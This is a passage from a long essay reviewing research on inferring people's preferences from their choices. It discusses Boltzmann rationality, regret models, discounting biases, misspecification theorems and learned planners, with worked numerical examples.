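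A version of the example in Gul and colleagues' paper shows how badly the Boltzmann rule can mislead an observer. Given a choice between the train and a bus of any one colour, a commuter takes the bus 60 percent of the time. When buses of three colours and the train are all available, she takes each bus 20 percent of the time and the train 40 percent. If we fit the rule to the two-way choices, we would infer that she likes every bus better than the train, but fitting it to the four-way choice would lead us to infer that she likes the train better than any bus.

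The commuter hasn't made a mistake. She may first decide between bus and train, choosing bus three times out of five, and then take whichever bus comes. Gul and colleagues generalise this into a model in which people first pick an attribute and then an option that has it, and show how to work out the relevant attributes from choices. In 1984, McFadden and Jerry Hausman published a test for the problem that compares estimates from a subset of the options with estimates from the full set. This part of the Boltzmann rule is therefore an ordinary empirical hypothesis, and economists have found it false in many settings and replaced it. The problem doesn't arise directly for a rater who only compares two chatbot answers, but it is more serious for someone inferring rewards from choices among many options, such as driving routes that differ by one side street.

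Systematic errors are harder to deal with than random ones. If errors are random, raters still choose the better option most of the time, and more data will reveal which one it is. But suppose raters value a short, accurate answer over a long, vague one by 1, while a bias toward length adds 2 to the long answer's appeal. With β = 1, they pick the long answer 73 percent of the time, and the fitted reward function scores it higher by 1. Another million comparisons would only make the wrong estimate more precise. The comparisons would look the same if the raters really did value length that much, and then the estimate would be right.

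### Judging by reward or by regret

A model of how people compare two courses of action must also specify what they add up when they judge each one. Researchers often show people two short clips of a robot or a game character, called segments, and ask which is better. They usually assume that the Boltzmann rule applies to the sum of the rewards within each segment. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far the decisions in it fall short of the best available ones.

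Suppose a van loses 1 point per move until it reaches its destination, which is five moves away. In one clip it makes two moves towards the destination, and in the other, two moves away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so on the standard assumption people should split evenly between them. On the regret assumption, people's choices depend on regret, which is the best total possible at the start minus the best total still possible after the clip, counting the points already lost. The best total at the start is −5. The first van can still finish with −5, so its regret is 0. The second is now seven moves away and can finish with −9 at best, so its regret is 4. With β = 1, the Boltzmann rule applied to regret predicts that 98 percent of people will prefer the first clip.

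The choice of assumption also affects what an observer can learn. If all clips have the same length, adding 2 points to every move doesn't change any comparison that the summed-reward rule predicts. But it turns a loss of 1 point per move into a gain of 1, so the best plan becomes driving around forever instead of reaching the destination. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons always identify the best policies if they are based on regret, but sometimes don't if they are based on summed reward.

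To find out which rule describes people better, they recruited participants online and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Players earned 50 dollars in the game for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost smaller amounts for moves and roadblocks. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, and the final data set had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The average prediction error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) was 0.69 for coin tossing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. These errors correspond to typical probabilities of 50, 54 and 57 percent for the answers people chose. Regret predicted the answers better than summed reward, but neither rule predicted individual answers well.

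This test was possible only because the experimenters had assigned the rewards themselves. They also discarded the data of anyone who did badly on a comprehension quiz or preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which they took as a sign of confusion or inattention. Judging those choices to be mistakes is easy to defend in a game where hitting a sheep costs 50 dollars, but no one has assigned rewards to the ways Ruth could spend her evenings.

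Using the wrong rule changes what the fitted numbers mean. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward. As the title suggests, the algorithm then learns how much worse each action is than the best one available, and its designers treat this as the action's reward.

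Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) write in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that summed reward is still the most common assumption. They note that the difference mostly disappears in current language model training, where people usually judge single answers, but they expect it to matter for longer tasks. They propose influencing people's judgments to fit the model, instead of changing the model. They tried showing participants the relevant totals, training them to follow a particular rule, and rewording the question. The first two brought judgments close to whichever rule the researchers chose. Rewording had significant effects only for some rules in some settings. When participants had to apply their training to a new game, they followed no single rule, possibly because they were tired.

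Under this approach, the planner starts to look like a set of instructions. Experimenters can test whether people followed the instructions, at least when the rewards are known. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't try to change what people want, and argue that engineers might prefer a convenient rule even with a perfect description of how people naturally judge.

### Measuring β

If choices determine only the product of β and the reward, we can still estimate β from choices whose rewards we already know. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, do this with a calibration phase. They give someone a known reward function, ask for feedback according to it, and find the β that best fits that feedback. They then use this β to infer an unknown reward function from further feedback. Earlier researchers had mostly set β to 1 without comment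 or picked some other constant.

In simulations on small grids, the calibrated β led to much better inferences than β = 1 when the simulated person was very noisy, and did about as well as the true value. Overestimating β was worse than underestimating it. Suppose someone slips once and picks the worse of two options whose rewards differ by 1. Under the true reward function, an observer who assumes β = 1 gives this choice a probability of 27 percent. An observer who assumes β = 5 gives it 0.7 percent, and so almost rules out the true reward function after one bad choice. An observer who underestimates β learns more slowly, but if the person never errs, the true reward function still fits as well as any other. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side.

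They also tested the method on seven people, who gave both comparisons and demonstrations. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Calibrating β improved what the algorithm learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly. The sample is very small, but the result makes sense because the same person can be reliable at one task and clumsy at another. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* goes further and lowers β for individual answers that seem biased.

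Calibration measures how well people pursue an aim that someone else has given them. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes one can "incept" a reward function into someone's head, and they consider how to get β in practice an open question. They mention averaging over many possible reward functions as an alternative to supplying a known one. The estimate of β would then depend on the size of the rewards in those functions, because the choices still determine only the product of β and the rewards. A more basic limitation is that even if calibration showed Ruth to be excellent at steering a van through a grid, this would be little evidence of how reliably she acts on her wish to sleep when the next episode is already playing.

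### Errors in the planner that do no harm

Even a calibrated Boltzmann rule is only roughly true of anyone. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. So it matters which errors in the planner spoil the inferred reward function.

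Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this with a set of theorems. They imagine an observer with unlimited data who assumes the person uses one planner when the person uses another. The observer can succeed weakly, by inferring a reward function that has the same best policies as the person's true one, or more strongly, by also ranking all the other policies correctly. The ranking matters whenever the best policy is unavailable.

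An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly identifies the best policies as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. The person's errors can otherwise follow any pattern. Suppose going to bed is best for Ruth, reading is second best and watching is worst, and she does them on 50, 20 and 30 percent of evenings. The observer correctly infers that bed is best, but he also infers that watching is better than reading. If a noisy party upstairs makes sleep impossible, his assistant will therefore start an episode instead of suggesting a book. To get the whole ranking right, the observer needs Ruth to be exactly Boltzmann-rational, although he can be wrong about the size of β.

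Skalse and Abate's theorem is consistent with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that too high a β does real damage. In the theorem, the observer has unlimited data and can consider rewards of any size, so a wrong β just rescales the inferred rewards. Ghosal and colleagues' observer had data on only a handful of choices and a fixed list of about a thousand candidate reward functions, which left little room for rescaling.

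Skalse and Abate show that the assumption that people choose optimally, by contrast, is not robust to any misspecification. Even if people do choose optimally, an observer can't learn their whole ranking of the options, because someone who always goes to bed never reveals whether she would rather read or watch. A Boltzmann chooser's errors do reveal this, because she picks the better of the two more often.

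Other errors are dangerous for almost any planner. A second paper by Skalse and Abate (2024), *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1. It shows that arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy can lead to a distance of almost 1 between the inferred reward function and the true one. For example, someone who goes to bed on 50.1 percent of evenings looks almost exactly like someone who does so on 49.9 percent, but the Boltzmann rule gives them opposite preferences. Confusing the two could do harm even though their choices are nearly even, because both might care a great deal and have a tiny β.

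A small error in the discount rate, the rate at which a person gives less weight to later rewards, can also produce a large error in the inferred reward. As the previous section mentioned, behaviour doesn't reveal bonuses that a person gets on entering a situation and loses on leaving it. These bonuses only cancel exactly if the observer has the right discount rate. If the rate is off by 0.001 and the bonus is a million, a reward of 1,000 is left over. These are worst cases, and an observer with good reason to rule out enormous hidden bonuses could avoid this one. Still, published estimates of human discount rates vary widely, so errors far larger than 0.001 are likely.

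These theorems assume that the person has a true reward function and that her behaviour comes from it. They describe how far a planner can be wrong before an observer can no longer infer that function, but they can't be used to identify it. The weaker guarantee requires the best action to also be the most common one, which is close to assuming that β is positive. With autoplay on, Ruth watches every time. This satisfies the condition if she wants the episodes but violates it if she wants sleep, so we would have to know what she wants to find out whether the theorem applies to her. If having preferences is only an interpretation that other people place on her, there may be no true reward function to recover.

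### Approximation, description and standard

Defenders of the Boltzmann rule usually call it a useful approximation. It is easy to compute, and it applies to demonstrations, comparisons and even presses of a stop button. It also tolerates some biases. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who neglected the future and people who cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience. A Boltzmann model with a calibrated β made better inferences about both groups than one with β = 1, though usually worse ones than a model of the actual bias. Calibration didn't help with simulated people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The researchers warn against treating all human behaviour as Boltzmann-rational.

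Another defence of the rule, that it adds as little as possible to what we know, doesn't justify assuming that β is positive. If all we know is a person's average reward, the Boltzmann formula gives the most spread-out choice probabilities that fit. But β is positive only if that average is higher than random choice would earn, and we can't check that without a reward function.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that the problems are more basic than the choice of noise. Its first objection is that rational choice theory, the view that people act to maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, describes human behaviour poorly. People anchor on irrelevant numbers, respond to the framing of a question and misjudge small probabilities, and many everyday problems are too hard for anyone to solve optimally. A reward function that scores one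 moment at a time also can't easily express a wish to keep a promise, because whether an action keeps a promise depends on what happened earlier.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some preferences are incomplete. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor regard them as equally good. If people like her split evenly, the Boltzmann rule assigns the two options equal rewards. One could test whether people value them equally by making one option slightly better, say with a small relocation grant. If she valued them equally, the grant should lead her to emigrate, but if she can't compare them, it may make no difference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that have found incomplete preferences, so this criticism is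 empirical too.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also criticise expected utility theory as a standard of rationality. Under this standard, a rational agent maximises the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. They argue that an agent can be rational without the fully consistent preferences this requires, and that the theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. If rational agents don't have to meet this standard, a choice that departs from it isn't an error for that reason alone, however accurately the Boltzmann rule predicts how often people make it.

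Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest replacing noise with resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. A habit, for example, may be a sensible way to save the effort of planning. Researchers can test this idea's predictions. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also recommend it as a way to make sense of people as rational creatures, and they think it could help to separate wants from errors where a preference for simplicity fails. That makes it a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense as well as a psychological hypothesis. I doubt that it is enough to decide Ruth's case, because the impulse and inertia planners could both be ways of saving effort, the first by not resisting the next episode and the second by not reaching for the remote.

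## Models with named biases written in beforehand

Boltzmann rationality allows only random errors. A researcher who thinks people err in a particular direction can write that error into the planner before fitting anything. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience.

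### Writing impatience into the planner

A hyperbolic discounter multiplies a reward that is d days away by 1 / (1 + kd), where a higher k means more impatience. Evans and colleagues apply this to a choice between $100 and $110 a day later. With k = 1, the payments are worth:

| When the payments come | $100 | $110 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today or tomorrow | 100 / 1 = 100 | 110 / 2 = 55 | $100 |
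| In 30 or 31 days | 100 / 31 = 3.23 | 110 / 32 = 3.44 | $110 |

Someone who picks the $110 a month ahead will therefore change her mind as the date approaches. She switches when the $100 is nine days away, because both payments are then worth 10. Her preference reverses between the two rows for any k above 0.1.

An exponential discounter multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor for each day of delay, so her preference between two rewards never reverses when both are delayed equally. If she takes off 10 percent a day, $110 tomorrow is worth $99 to her today, so she prefers $100 today. Delaying both rewards by thirty days shrinks their values in the same proportion, so she still prefers the $100.

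Whether people's choices reverse like this is an empirical question. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite extensive behavioural research in which hyperbolic discounting fits people better than exponential discounting. To call the reversal a bias is a further step, because a perfectly rational person could make the same choices. Suppose she doesn't discount at all, but hates refusing money that she could have at once, and would give up $15 to avoid it. Her reward function then depends on when she chooses:

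| Day on which she chooses | $100 on day 30 | $110 on day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 100 | 110 |
| Day 30 | 100 | 110 − 15 = 95 |

A planner that always takes the larger number picks the $110 on day 0 and the $100 on day 30, as the hyperbolic discounter does. The planner might pay on day 0 to lock in the $110, and a hyperbolic discounter who foresaw her change of mind would too.

Further choices could be evidence against this reward function. It implies that on day 30 she would wait a day for $120, while a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 would not. But a more elaborate reward function could also fit a refusal to wait. The reversal is a bias only if closeness alone shouldn't change a preference, as in Shah's example of the chocolates. Researchers who also call it a mistake, meaning that she fails her own aims, assume that her day 0 ranking expresses those aims better than her day 30 ranking.

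### Alice, Beth and the donut shop

A discount rule doesn't fully determine what someone does, because her choices also depend on whether she foresees her own changes of mind. A naive planner assumes that her future self will weigh the options as she does now, while a sophisticated planner predicts her future choices correctly. In Evans and colleagues' program, the two differ only in the delay they use when predicting a later choice. The sophisticated planner resets it to zero, as her later self will.

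Their example is a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Alice sets out on the shortest route to the cafe but goes into the more distant donut branch on the way. Beth takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids that branch.

To see how discounting could explain both walks, suppose a donut is worth 5, the cafe is worth 12, and k = 1 per step. The cafe is eight steps from the start, and the nearer donut branch is four steps away in another direction.

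| Where Alice is | Donut | Cafe |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 / 5 = 1.00 | 12 / 9 = 1.33 |
| One step from the second branch, four from the cafe | 5 / 2 = 2.50 | 12 / 5 = 2.40 |

Alice, who is naive, leaves for the cafe and ends up with a donut. Beth has the same rewards but is sophisticated, so she knows she wouldn't get past the second branch. A ten-step detour to the cafe is worth 12 / 11 = 1.09 to her, still more than the nearer donut.

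Alice's walk is informative because it is a bad way to get either meal. With these distances and a donut worth 5, a naive planner would take her route only if the cafe were worth between 9 and 12.5. Below 9, the planner would go straight to the nearer donut shop, and above 12.5, they would walk past the second one. Evans and colleagues' algorithm similarly infers from her walk that either her choices are very noisy, or she is naive and values the cafe more than the donut, but not much more.

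The algorithm infers the bias and the preferences together. It treats the person's rewards, beliefs, discount rate, noise level and type of planner as unknown, gives every value within a set range the same initial probability, and uses Bayes' rule to work out which combinations best explain the walk. Often several combinations explain it. If the noodle shop is closed, for instance, Beth may have been avoiding donuts, or heading for noodles without knowing it was closed.

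In another example, the same person makes three trips and eats donuts on two of them. The algorithm still gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe. Without time-inconsistent planners on its list, it would infer that she prefers donuts and treat her one trip to the cafe as noise. The algorithm uses the data to choose between the planners on its list, but the researchers wrote the list, and they left off the planners that reverse or ignore what a person wants, which appear in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

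### Whose wants did the experiment measure?

Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm's inferences with those of human subjects. In one experiment, 120 people saw two trips suggesting that the walker liked the cafe, then rated four explanations of Alice's or Beth's walk. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth.

In another experiment, 31 people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's, in their own words and without seeing earlier trips. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences, such as liking the second donut branch better, more often than temptation. The algorithm also rated those explanations above temptation, because temptation explains the walks only if the rewards fall within a narrow range.

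Finally, 50 people saw the three trips and said which food the person preferred. The cafe got 54 percent of the answers, give or take 7 points, which is close to the algorithm's 59 percent but also compatible with an even split. The algorithm's figure is a probability that the cafe is the favourite, whereas the 54 percent is a share of answers. If all 50 people had thought the cafe 59 percent likely to be the favourite and had named the likelier option, the cafe would have got every answer.

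These experiments test how people attribute preferences. They can't test whether the attributions are right, because Alice is fictional and there is no fact about what she wanted for lunch. Evans and colleagues justify the comparison by assuming that people are good at inferring each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations. That is plausible, but the subjects may also share a convention that donuts are tempting and vegetables are good for you. One could test this by swapping the labels, so that Alice sets out for donuts and ends up in the vegetarian cafe. The algorithm's calculations would stay the same. If people stopped mentioning temptation, their judgments would depend on something other than the path she took.

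If a designer has decided that an assistant should interpret people as other people do, agreement with human judges is the right test. The experiments give no reason for that decision, and Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative to human judgment as a priority for later work.

### A known bias can still hide the reward

Alice and Beth want the same things and discount in the same way, but Skalse and Abate argue that there is no single answer to which of them planned better once preferences change over time. In their example, someone can buy a gym membership (reward −1), exercise (−16), and then enjoy the benefits (30), or go home at any point before exercising (0). With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it beats going home. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home looks better.

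A naive planner buys the gym membership but then goes home instead of exercising. A sophisticated planner foresees this and never buys it. Skalse and Abate add a resolute planner, who sticks to her original ranking, buys the membership and exercises. If discounting were exponential, all three would be equally good. Under hyperbolic discounting, each is best by a different definition of optimal behaviour, so a researcher has to choose one before saying which behaviour is the error.

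Suppose an observer somehow knows that she is naive, that she discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, and how noisy her choices are. Her behaviour still doesn't reveal whether she should exercise. Here are two reward functions for the gym:

| | Buy | Exercise | Enjoy the benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Likes having a membership | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In both rows, buying looks worth 1 to her at the start, and exercising looks worth −1 once she has bought. A noisy naive planner would therefore make each choice with the same probability in both rows. But an assistant that adds up her rewards without discounting would have her buy and exercise in the first row (a total of 13), and buy but not exercise in the second (a total of 1, against 0 if she exercises).

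Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every environment if the person and the assistant discount the next step differently. An observer can reduce the ambiguity by ruling out some rewards in advance, for example by assuming that nobody enjoys owning a gym membership for its own sake. That assumption is reasonable for most people, but it isn't derived from their behaviour.

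### Simulated people with known rewards

Measuring how much harm a wrong planner does requires knowing the true reward function. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulated people, whose reward functions they set themselves. They explain that they couldn't get the true reward from real people, because asking subjects what they wanted would have required assumptions about the biases in their answers.

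They built the biases by altering the Bellman equation, a standard formula for planning. It gives the value of a situation as the reward from the best available action plus the discounted value of whatever situation comes next, averaged over the possible outcomes. Changing one part of the equation at a time produces different biases:

| Part of the equation | Change | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Better actions are only more likely | Boltzmann noise |
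| Probabilities of outcomes | Likely outcomes seem even likelier | Illusion of control |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Good outcomes seem likelier | Optimism |
| Size of the reward | Large amounts shrink, and losses can weigh more than gains | Prospect bias |
| Adding up of rewards | Peak moments count for more than the total | Extremal bias |
| Discounting or planning horizon | Later rewards count for too little | Myopia |

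Each change has an adjustable parameter. For the illusion of control, it is the power to which the model raises every probability before rescaling them to sum to 1. With a power of 2, the simulated person treats an 80 percent chance as 94 percent.

Chan and colleagues tested these simulated people in 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten situations, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions. An observer who knew the bias exactly watched up to 30 steps and calculated the probability of each candidate. After 30 steps, the observer had learned more from the biased person than from a perfectly rational one in at least one setting of every bias except prospect bias.

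A driving simulation shows why. A driver wants to merge into the right lane, and an observer has to work out which of four possible weights she gives to keeping up her speed. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges between the same two cars however much she cares about speed. If she plans only three or five steps ahead and cares enough about speed, she leaves the road to overtake. The observer typically gave the true weight a probability of 50 percent when the driver planned three steps ahead, 44 percent when she planned five, and 25 percent when she planned seven, which is no better than guessing among the four weights.

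This benefit depends on knowing the bias. When the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, his inferences could be worse than if he had ignored the behaviour and kept his initial probabilities. Suppose a short-sighted person picks a small reward nearby because she can't see as far as the large one. An observer who thinks she considered both will conclude that she doesn't value the large one much, and he will become more confident each time she makes the same choice.

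Chan and colleagues found that approximate knowledge of a bias often helped. An observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. In some tests, even assuming the wrong kind of myopia was good enough. But to use this with a real person, one has to know already that she is myopic. The simulated people counted as myopic because the researchers had set 0.99 as the correct discount factor in the environment.

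### When small errors in the planner stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct planner leads to a nearly correct reward function, and proved that in the worst case it doesn't. For any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward function is very far from the inferred one.

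Their proof constructs a person with an unusual bias. Suppose the observer sees her set a dial to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to his model, people who choose 1 usually like high settings. She actually likes low settings, but she wildly overvalues a tiny interval around the exact setting he happened to see. Because the interval is so small, her overall behaviour hardly differs from what the model predicts. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, since their bias would have to match the observer's data.

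They also prove a reassuring result under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further must never make that action more likely again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average gap between the true and assumed behaviour, so halving the gap halves the limit on the error.

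The condition can fail for ordinary planners. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when a certain reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. In their simulations of three grid mazes and a spacecraft-landing game, however, the reward error stayed small when the behavioural gap was small. The simulated biases were short-sightedness, false beliefs about how the world responds, and not having finished learning the game.

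Hong and colleagues then collected landing attempts from ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these people's pooled play and treated it as the true human planner. As they moved the assumed planner from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the inferred reward became steadily more accurate. They could measure the accuracy because the reward was the position of the landing pad, which the game had fixed.

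Their theorem also assumes that enough knowledge of the planner would leave only one reward function that fits the data best. Hong and colleagues call this assumption strong and treat the ambiguity between reward functions as a separate problem. Their condition concerns how someone's behaviour would change if her wants changed. A researcher can observe this change by moving a landing pad, but not by watching someone whose wants stay the same.

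### Inferring the bias itself

Recent work has instead tried to infer the bias. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model drivers who save effort by attending to only some of the objects on the road. A driver used to southern California, for example, might habitually ignore ice. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits and tried to recover those habits from 125 drives each. They recovered a tendency to ignore traffic cones, which carried a 10-point penalty for hitting them, more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars, which carried a 100-point penalty. Parked cars are so dangerous that drivers have a strong reason to notice them whatever their habits. These inferences rely on fixed rewards, because a driver who skids across ice has neglected it only if she didn't want to skid.

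Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that some biases cannot be detected from choices alone. Suppose a recommendation satisfies one user 40 percent of the time, but she misremembers half of the failures as successes, so she experiences a success rate of 70 percent. An unbiased user who has the same initial expectations, and whose recommendations succeed 70 percent of the time, will make choices with exactly the same probabilities, however long the observer watches. No method that uses only their choices can identify the biased user more reliably than guessing.

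Confirmation bias is different because it grows with a person's confidence: the surer she is that something is good, the more bad experiences she explains away. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect it by making a trusted option fail many times in a row, since an unbiased user gives up on the option while a biased one stays. The same test can miss a fixed distortion, such as overlooking some successes, because a user with that distortion sees repeated failures just as an unbiased user does. The test also requires the observer to know what counts as a failure. If a platform shows Ruth a run of episodes meant to be dull and she keeps watching, she may be explaining away her boredom, or she may not be bored.

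### Two selves on a platform

Kleinberg and colleagues, who wrote about the party guest and the potato chips, turned their two selves into a model of a platform user. After each item, the impulsive self continues with probability p, whatever the reflective self thinks. The reflective self wants to continue with probability q and decides only when the impulsive one is inactive. It also decides whether to visit the platform at all. Each item it wants is worth v, and time spent on any item costs W. The average session then has

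1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p) items,

of which the reflective self wanted only the first term. A visit is worth

(v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

to the reflective self. Take a user with q = 0.75, v = 2 and W = 1, and suppose the platform makes its content harder to stop watching:

| p | Items per session | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
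| Above 0.8 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

A platform that maximises viewing stops at eight items, where the visit is worth nothing to her. If it goes any further, its heaviest user suddenly quits. But a platform could also reach eight items by making its content interesting for longer, with p = 0 and q = 0.875, and the visit would then be worth 8. The session length is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which has happened.

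Kleinberg and colleagues suggest further ways to test the psychology in the model. Sessions getting longer while fewer people visit would be a sign of a high p, as would users leaving as soon as the platform suggests a break. A platform can also ask people how long they meant to stay. But they acknowledge that some conclusions can't come from data alone, because they depend on a designer's intuition about how a feature such as autoplay affects p.

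The formula counts only the reflective self's value, just as the researchers counted only the forward-looking self's preferences for the party guest. If the formula also counted the impulsive self's enjoyment, and each unwanted item gave that self a pleasure worth 1, the pleasure would offset the loss from the item and a long session would do the user no harm. Asking people how long they meant to stay doesn't settle which self should count, because answering prompts them to reflect.

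Later models keep the same ranking. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), a "fully rational" reflective system decides whether to engage, and an impulsive one decides for how long. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, so that algorithms trained on them learn what people react to.

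*Compass* (2026) describes a browser extension that asks people what they want from YouTube Shorts while they are scrolling, then simulates viewing behaviour to steer the recommendations towards it. Users can revise their answers as their views change, so the designers don't have to guess what users would say on reflection. But the designers did decide that a person's answer to a prompt should override how that person was scrolling a moment earlier.

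## Models that learn human bias from data

Evans and colleagues and Chan and colleagues had to decide which biases to write into their planners. People may also have biases that nobody has thought of, so an obvious alternative is to learn the planner from behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. In one of their examples, a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. But software that models her as a hyperbolic discounter might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

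### A planner that can be trained

Shah and colleagues use a neural network as the planner, which takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Its layers imitate a standard planning algorithm, in which each step spreads the value of a rewarding square to neighboring squares. The network is differentiable, so the researchers can calculate how a small change in any weight or reward would change the actions it predicts. If the rewards are known, they can adjust the weights until the predicted actions match the observed ones, or they can hold the weights fixed and adjust the rewards instead.

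Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behavior alone can't determine both the planner and the rewards, so each of the paper's two algorithms adds some information. The known-rewards algorithm gets 7,000 policies and their reward functions. It learns the planner from these, freezes it, and infers the rewards behind another 1,000 policies. The near-rational algorithm gets no reward functions. It first trains the planner to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies.

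The policies came from simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were optimal, some were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, some were short-sighted, and some were too confident or not confident enough that their moves would succeed. Each kind also had a noisy version, which makes twelve. To score an algorithm, the researchers planned perfectly with the rewards it had inferred and calculated how much of the maximum true reward this collected. They also moved the walls and checked how often the learned planner and rewards predicted the agents' next moves. These are the averages over the twelve kinds of agent:

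| Version | True reward collected | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Known rewards | 89.5% | 60% |
| Near-rational start | 86.4% | 61% |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 59% |
| Assumes optimal choice | 67.0% | 59% |
| Learns planner and rewards with no extra information | 2.6% | 69% |

Learning the planner beat assuming one, on average. The known-rewards algorithm did best on noisy hyperbolic discounters, where it collected almost 99 percent of the reward and the Boltzmann assumption about 76 percent. But the neural network was a clumsy planner. When the researchers replaced it with an exact planner for optimal agents, they collected 98.1 percent of the reward from optimal agents, against 86.9 percent for the known-rewards algorithm. The exact planner also beat both learning algorithms on every biased agent without noise, although it was wrong about the bias each time. (With noisy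 agents it could fail completely, and it collected less than 9 percent from some of them.)

Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a neural network was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias, and that for the foreseeable future designers will need some knowledge of human biases as well as data. Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help much more than they did, and that he wouldn't bet on the paper mattering for the alignment of advanced AI.

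Later work has largely overcome the engineering problem. *Supervised Reward Inference* trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner. The method gets close to the best possible score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. In simulated robot tasks, it can learn from arbitrarily bad demonstrations, as long as they contain some information about the goal. It can do this because its training data pair behaviour with the true rewards, and it assumes that people will keep behaving as they did in those data.

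### What the algorithms take for granted

The version in the last row of the table had no such help. It predicted the agents' moves best, but its inferred rewards did about as well as a random reward function, which would collect about zero. (The paper reports exactly 2.6 percent for all twelve kinds of agent, which is odd, but a variant that trained the planner and the rewards in turn did no better, at −3.9 percent.) Each successful version has an anchor, meaning an assumption that constrains the inferred rewards, which is unrelated to the anchoring effect.

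The known-rewards algorithm relies on somebody's statement of what the person wanted in the training tasks. Suppose the training tasks are Ruth's evenings with autoplay on, and a researcher labels them with a reward of 10 for sleep and 4 for episodes. The network learns that Ruth gives in to autoplay. If she then lets a podcast app play one programme after another, the algorithm will infer very little about whether she likes podcasts. If the researcher swaps the two numbers, the network learns that Ruth chooses whatever she values more, and the algorithm infers that she loves podcasts. Both labels fit her evenings perfectly, and the researcher's choice between them affects every later inference.

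Evidence can still count against a label when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust point out that a model with a wrong assumption can fit the observed policy perfectly but get the rewards wrong and mispredict what people would do in new conditions. If Ruth wants episodes and always takes the larger reward, she should press play herself when autoplay is off. If she goes to bed instead, that combination of label and planner is wrong. But a researcher could keep the label by switching to the inertia planner, under which Ruth doesn't make the effort to reach for the remote.

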